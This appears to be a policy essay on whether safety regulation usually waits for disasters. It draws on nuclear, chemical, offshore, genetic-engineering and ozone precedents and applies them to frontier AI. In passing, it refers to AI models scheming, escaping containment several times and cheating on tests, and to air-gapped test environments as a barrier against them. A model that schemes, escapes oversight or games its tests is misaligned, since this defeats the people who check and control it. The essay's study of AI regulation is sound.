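In every reactive case a public body had warned of the danger before the disaster, and usually someone had also worked out much of the remedy. Victoria had a finished national standard. Britain had safety-case rules for chemical sites, but they didn't cover its offshore platforms. The main effect of the disasters was that governments decided to impose binding duties on operators, and often funded enforcement. Flixborough fits this pattern least well, because experts developed most of the operator's specific duties in the ten years after it.

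*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion from other accidents, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the shuttle Challenger. People knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. However, anyone who starts from a disaster will probably find somebody who saw it coming, so a fair test would also count warnings about plants that never exploded. The paper does not argue for early rules on AI catastrophe, since it rejects talk of AI as a disaster in itself.

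American reactors and recombinant DNA are the clear exceptions to the pattern of regulation following disaster. Western Australia and Ireland are partial exceptions, because they imposed safety-case rules with no disaster at home but could point to disasters abroad. British reactor licensing is an exception only if the Windscale fire doesn't count as a disaster.

In these cases, regulating before a disaster took no longer than regulating after one. American reactor regulation took nine years to go from the first official warning to the first binding duty, and the British rules on genetic manipulation took four, both without waiting for a disaster. The rules that followed disasters took nine years in Victoria, 13 for British platforms and 16 for British chemical sites. However, the comparison leaves out the slowest cases, the hazards that officials warned about but never regulated.

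Europe's rules for the largest AI models would look anticipatory in this table. The AI Act named the models' systemic risks in 2024, the code of practice supplied a workable design in July 2025, and the duties began in August. The duties fall short of a full major-hazard regime only in their content.

The nine rows provide fewer than nine independent tests, because five of them derive from one design. Britain's Advisory Committee on Major Hazards and HSE developed a scheme that shaped the European directive, the offshore rules and the Australian standard. Those five rows show that governments copy each other after accidents, but they give little evidence about whether a country with nobody to copy would have behaved the same way.

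### How often disasters change the law

The largest study of the question, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries over eight years with indicators of each country's policy on reducing disaster risk. Neither the frequency of disasters nor their severity, measured by deaths, losses and the number of people affected, was generally associated with better policy. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt adds that the result did not depend on a country's level of development or on the type of disaster.

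This is weaker evidence about industrial accidents, because a legislature can regulate the operator of a chemical works, but a storm has no operator. Eight years is also a short time, since Britain's first specific duties on chemical sites took effect almost nine years after Flixborough. But the study of thousands of events by Nohrstedt and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that a disaster normally produces better rules.

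Birkland's research on focusing events does not supply a rate for industrial disasters either. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland explains that the earlier work measured how much an event enlarged the political agenda, with little attention to what people then said about it. Birkland now calls the original theory, in which events teach policymakers about the real problem, "at best incomplete". An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it cannot create a policy on its own. Opponents try to slow things down until the discussion turns to costs.

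Edward Balleisen, an editor of the 2017 book *Policy Shock*, has tried to separate significant regulatory change from the cosmetic kind. His list, in Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, has five factors:

- how much effort the government had already put into a reform that opponents had blocked;
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were obvious villains and victims;
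- whether people saw the crisis as something that could happen to them;
- how convincing a story advocates could tell about it;
- whether several crises came in succession.

Piper Alpha meets the first two conditions well. Union officials had given advice in 1980 that was rejected, and a court had already fined the company over a death. The AI breaches of 2026 meet the first and last conditions well, since legislators had bills on file and several companies disclosed incidents within weeks. But the breaches killed or injured no one, and a company that loses some credentials is a poor substitute for human victims.

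Balleisen proposed these factors as a model to explore and did not measure them. He also thought that regulatory change often takes a decade or more after a crisis, and that Deepwater Horizon might have led to only limited or cosmetic change. *Recalibrating risk*, the book's concluding chapter (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), cites an extensive literature on how disasters and scandals stimulate regulation. The project's own case studies cover oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Because they all begin with a crisis, they cannot show how often governments regulate without one.

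### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone layer

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, compared events that did and did not lead to treaties. The Three Mile Island accident led to none. Its radiation stayed almost entirely within the United States, which could fix the failures the accident exposed without other countries. The American industry did set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance.

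Within five months of Chernobyl, states adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. Fallout had crossed borders, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. After the disaster, nuclear operators also founded a world association modelled on the American institute, which had been set up after a near miss.

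The ozone case is the most hopeful precedent for regulating before mass deaths occur. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then widely used in industry, could damage the ozone layer. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for ten years. In 1985 scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol without first needing evidence of mass deaths. A United Nations body had prepared the negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed profitable alternatives and now supported regulation. AI companies have no comparable substitute that would let them give up their most capable models and keep their profits.

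The newsletter's comparison suggests that institutions and solutions have to exist before the shock. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led internationally only to a non-binding plan. However, a treaty between governments differs from a regime for operators, and Three Mile Island did change American rules on emergency planning. The newsletter also chose its cases partly because people often cite them in debates about AI, and it offers its conclusions as "a rough map", not as a way to predict what will happen.

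COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have begun with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, though its origin is still disputed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that people used to argue for controls on a technology, records some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but no significant policy change by December 2023. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, but it deals with preparedness and sharing medicines, has no direct means of enforcement, and does not include the United States. The pandemic has not led to strict regulation of the laboratories under suspicion, probably in part because nobody could show that one of them was to blame.

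The size of the harm is also a poor guide because a strong public reaction can follow events that hurt nobody. The same list includes Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Her birth harmed no one, but it was among the events that preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops, which had little to do with cloning. AI Impacts warns that it did not study all its examples thoroughly.

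### Six conditions behind the early regimes

Six conditions could explain why some governments moved early. None of them was present in every case.

| Condition | Early regimes that had it | Early regimes that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard had already shown itself in some other way | American reactors, Western Australia, Ireland | Recombinant DNA |
| The state controlled a key input | American reactors (uranium), US rules on recombinant DNA (research grants) | British rules on recombinant DNA, Ireland |
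| There were few operators | American reactors | Recombinant DNA |
| The people doing the work wanted rules | Recombinant DNA; American reactors in part | Unclear for Western Australia and Ireland |
| There was a template to copy | Western Australia, Ireland | American reactors, recombinant DNA |
| Insurers refused full cover | American reactors | No sign of it elsewhere |

Spaceflight has few operators, everyone knows that rockets can kill, and NASA has long experience of writing safety standards for crews. Congress still postponed the rules, as the companies wanted, which suggests that these conditions are not enough. The American bills on recombinant DNA failed after scientists turned against them, and the ozone treaty came after its largest opponent changed sides. Judging by these cases, the attitude of the people to be regulated may matter more than any other condition on the list, though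 Norway's platforms and Longford show that a government can overrule their objections after an accident.

There is little evidence for ranking the six conditions by importance, because the table has only four early regimes. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 64 possible combinations, and almost any theory about which combination matters could fit four cases. The cases show that an early regime is possible, but they are too few to estimate how likely one is or to identify which missing condition would prevent it.

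For AI, the best matches are a template and a small number of operators. The others hold in part.

**A hazard shown by other means.** The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 demonstrated the hazard for AI. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take the incident as evidence that concern about scheming models is "no longer hypothetical". It is more like the test reactor that engineers destroyed in Idaho than like a disaster, because it demonstrated a mechanism without the consequences. Reactor experts could then calculate what an accident in a larger reactor would do, but nobody has a comparable calculation of how stolen credentials would lead to 50 deaths.

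**Control of an input.** The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that companies need to train large models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling chips as governments control fissile material. One scheme, "Chips for Peace", would have states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny hardware to countries that stay out. But private companies make, sell and own the chips, while the United States government owned all the country's enriched uranium in 1950. The government restricts chip exports but has no routine way to withhold chips from an American developer that cannot show its model is safe.

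Government purchasing might give the state another way to influence AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require audits when they buy frontier AI systems, with stronger requirements in fields such as defence and health. This would work much like NIH's research grants and have the same gap, since a company could avoid the audits by declining the money.

**Few operators.** Barkett and colleagues describe a competition among "a handful of frontier laboratories", so a regulator could assign a team to each. Victoria managed with one officer for every eight sites, though an AI company would need far more attention than a warehouse. But the people able to judge the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, and Barkett and colleagues expect outsiders to fall further behind the companies each year in what they can assess.

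The number of operators also depends on which models the law covers. Under a fixed computing threshold like California's, more companies will qualify as computing gets cheaper. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best, which would keep the number small. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it would no longer meet that definition.

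**Developers who want rules.** Anthropic has written its own bill, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed in September 2026 that development should slow. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's stricter bill, so developers' support seems to depend on the rule. They have one reason to want rules for each other. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI version of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including careful companies. A careful company therefore gains from a law that binds careless ones.

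Companies that welcome rules can also end up writing them. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies' safety policies with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. AI companies define, carry out and enforce most of their own safety commitments. The European and Illinois rules have begun to change this, but only slightly.

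AI legislators have several templates to copy, including the safety case and California's statute, and three states have already passed laws with the same core. It is less clear whether the older templates suit AI. Hatz lists objections to the nuclear comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, involves many private developers and changes quickly. She replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair argument for research, but a regulator choosing a rule to copy needs one that will work for AI.

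**Insurers who refuse cover.** Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks of AI, according to Trout, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle outstanding requests from insurers about AI exclusions. The reactor industry faced a similar gap in 1957, and its need for cover let Congress strengthen the regulator. AI companies have less need to accept stronger regulation in exchange for cover, because they have kept training models without full cover.

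Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would create the pressure by law. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly, and would bar a company from relying on an insurer that it owns alone. The joint insurer could set conditions, inspect companies and refuse cover, much as a regulator does, but he doubts that it will appear without a mandate. He accepts that there is a real risk that insured developers would take less care because someone else would pay, and argues that cover reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh that temptation.

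### Rivalry with China and the speed of progress

The reactor regime developed during the Cold War, so rivalry with another power does not rule out early regulation. That rivalry helped produce the 1954 Act, but it also contributed to the commissioners' hasty approval of the Fermi reactor.

Today's rivalry works more directly against caution. Barkett and colleagues describe competition between the laboratories, heightened by the contest between the United States and China, as a pressure few industries have faced outside wartime. They think it has reversed the burden of proof, so people who urge caution must now show that a system is dangerous. A safety case would require companies to show that their systems are safe, so companies in a race have reason to resist one.

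An agreement with China would ease the problem, but nuclear history is not encouraging. After the Second World War, the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Another suggests that competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and that safety work can raise the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

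The United States licensed its own reactors without waiting for a treaty, and it could do the same with AI. The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because delaying a licence for a power station in Michigan did little military harm, whereas the models an AI regulator would hold back may be the ones officials most want for defence.

Regulating fast enough is the harder problem. If a federal regime had started from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 and moved as fast as Victoria did after Longford, developers would have to submit safety cases by April 2030. At Britain's pace after Piper Alpha, the deadline would be December 2033. Both governments were under pressure from a disaster, and the equipment they regulated changed little in the meantime.

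Delay may also make the rules harder to pass. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe looks like proof of safety and becomes a reason to accept the next, more capable one. One answer is to begin with modest duties and tighten them on a schedule, as governments did in the ozone treaty. The Option Space calls this design "start-and-strengthen". Europe's chemical directive developed similarly, with two amendments in its first six years.

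### Four routes to an early regime

Governments in these cases used four routes to impose duties early, or to prepare to do so, and a government can use more than one. American reactor regulation, for example, began with control of uranium and moved to a general Act.

Britain, the United States and Europe each began with a general Act and added details later. Within ten months of the Flixborough explosion, Britain's 1974 Act bound employers to protect the public. Legislators did not have to agree first on what made a plant safe, and a regulator could add rules as it learned. The main failure was delay, as existing chemical sites did not have to produce a safety case until 1989. The American Act of 1954 had detailed rules within two years, because the Atomic Energy Commission already had a procedure and reviewers who knew how to use it. Europe's AI Act has so far been closer to the American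 pace, with a code of practice ready a year after the Act entered into force.

Detailed rules written before any accident may also guard against the wrong kind of accident, as the American reactor rules did before Three Mile Island. AI legislators have already made a similar mistake by leaving incidents during structured testing out of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Two features of the older regimes limit the damage from a wrong guess. The first is a duty on the operator to look for hazards that the regulator has not listed, like the study that Esso never did at Longford. The second is a barrier that works whatever causes the accident, like the containment building at Three Mile Island. For AI, a comparable barrier would be a test environment with no physical connection to the internet. It would contain an agent whether the agent was trying to cheat on a test or had some motive nobody had thought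 of, but it would not contain a model that customers were already using.

**Copying an existing regime** is the quickest way to get a detailed text. Western Australia made the national standard binding a year after its publication, and Britain had offshore regulations two years after Lord Cullen's report. But a government may copy the rules without building the inspectorate, as Western Australia did when it relied on outside consultants. It may also copy the original's faults. New York and Illinois, for example, copied a Californian law that gives the state no power to stop a dangerous model.

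**Controlling an input** is the fastest route to an actual restriction, because a government can use an existing power instead of passing a new statute. The Atomic Energy Commission did this with its uranium, NIH with its research grants, and the Commerce Department with its export controls on two Anthropic models.

Controlling an input fails when people can do without it, as companies with no federal grants could under the NIH guidelines. Controlling chips would be less effective than controlling uranium in one respect, because a reactor needs new fuel from time to time, while a company can use the chips it has bought for years. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, a rule on chips would not cover them. The countries that control the supply would also decide who may have advanced AI, and Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear regime have long complained of that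 kind of inequality.

A near-miss trigger is worth little unless it gives regulators a general power to demand evidence of safety. Within 20 months of the Ekofisk fire, Norway had extended a general working-environment law to its fixed platforms. The American spaceflight law, by contrast, allows only a rule against the particular fault involved in a near miss, and it has produced no such rule in 22 years.

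It also depends on people recognising near misses. Engineers at NASA had recorded damage to the seals on the space shuttle's boosters for years before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Barkett and colleagues write that each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, so people came to treat the warnings as reassurance. In the 1980s, according to Kroll and colleagues, operators and regulators discounted early incidents with the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that went on to cause several deaths and injuries.

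An AI company that has contained a dozen escapes might likewise come to see them as routine. An outside investigator would be less likely to, and Balleisen, and Barkett and colleagues, both point to the American National Transportation Safety Board as a model. Barkett and colleagues would add an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, like aviation's. But the Board can only make recommendations, as it did after the SpaceShipTwo crash, so another body needs the power to stop further flights.
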